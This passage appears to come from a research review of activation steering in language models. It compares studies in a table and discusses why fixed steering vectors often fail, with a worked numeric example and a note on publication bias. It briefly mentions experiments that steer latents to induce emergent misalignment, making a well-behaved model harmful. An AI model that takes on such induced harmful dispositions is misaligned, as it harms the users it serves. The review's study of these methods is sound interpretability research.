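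| Jung and colleagues | Types of story event | Pilot in two models | Worked in OLMo, failed in Gemma |
| Anthropic | Bias and political opinions | None | Some success, with side effects |
| Basu and colleagues | Warnings in particular cases | None | Small or no benefit |
| Liu | Answers to medical questions | None; 29 settings tested | No reliable benefit |
| Walsh and Barkett | Size of bets | None | No control |
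| Bourrel and colleagues | Words in a transcript | Search over layers, strengths and directions | Very small benefit |

Testing candidates by intervention probably helps. About four in five of the latents that Vetter and colleagues chose from descriptions did not produce emergent misalignment, so a researcher relying on one description would probably have picked a latent that didn't work. But testing can find a good feature only if the candidates include one. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 different latents, while Bourrel and colleagues searched many settings for a few group labels that may have little to do with the errors. Cho and colleagues, however, achieved a modest effect with a probe direction they had not screened by intervention.

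It may also be easier to change a disposition than to supply a correct answer. Many different replies can be sarcastic or hostile, but a medical question usually has only one right answer, and steering a model towards "correct" can't supply an answer the model lacks. However, this doesn't explain Liu's result, because the model usually answered those questions correctly when it tried again. Dispositions are also not always easy to steer. Steering did not control willingness to take risks in Gemma 3, and steering towards social events failed in Gemma 4. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA may be an intermediate case, since a general shift away from popular but false answers could correct many of them at once.

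Interventions may also fail because they use one fixed vector to correct different errors. Suppose a model warns about a patient when an internal score is above zero. Two hazardous cases score 1 and −1, and two harmless cases score −0.5 and −3. Adding 1.5 to every score catches the missed hazard but also causes a false alarm on the harmless case that scored −0.5. Any fixed amount that catches the missed hazard will also cause this false alarm, because the hazard scores lower than the harmless case. A probe might tell the two cases apart, but adding the same vector for every patient doesn't use that information.

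A fixed vector suits a persona better because every answer needs the same shift. In a real model, later layers can respond differently to the same vector in different cases, so a fixed edit may do better than this example suggests. Liu trained a network to compute a separate edit for each activation. This improved accuracy slightly, which fits the hypothesis, but training the edit directly may have helped as much as varying it.

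The studies also define success differently. Experiments that make a well-behaved model harmful start with a rate of harmful behavior near zero, so they have more room to show an effect than experiments that try to remove a system's remaining errors.

Publication bias could also distort the comparison. Researchers may not write up an ordinary failure to steer, while a failure despite an almost perfect probe is surprising enough to publish. The published cases therefore can't show how often steering with a readable feature succeeds, or whether nearly perfect probes fail to steer more often than mediocre ones.
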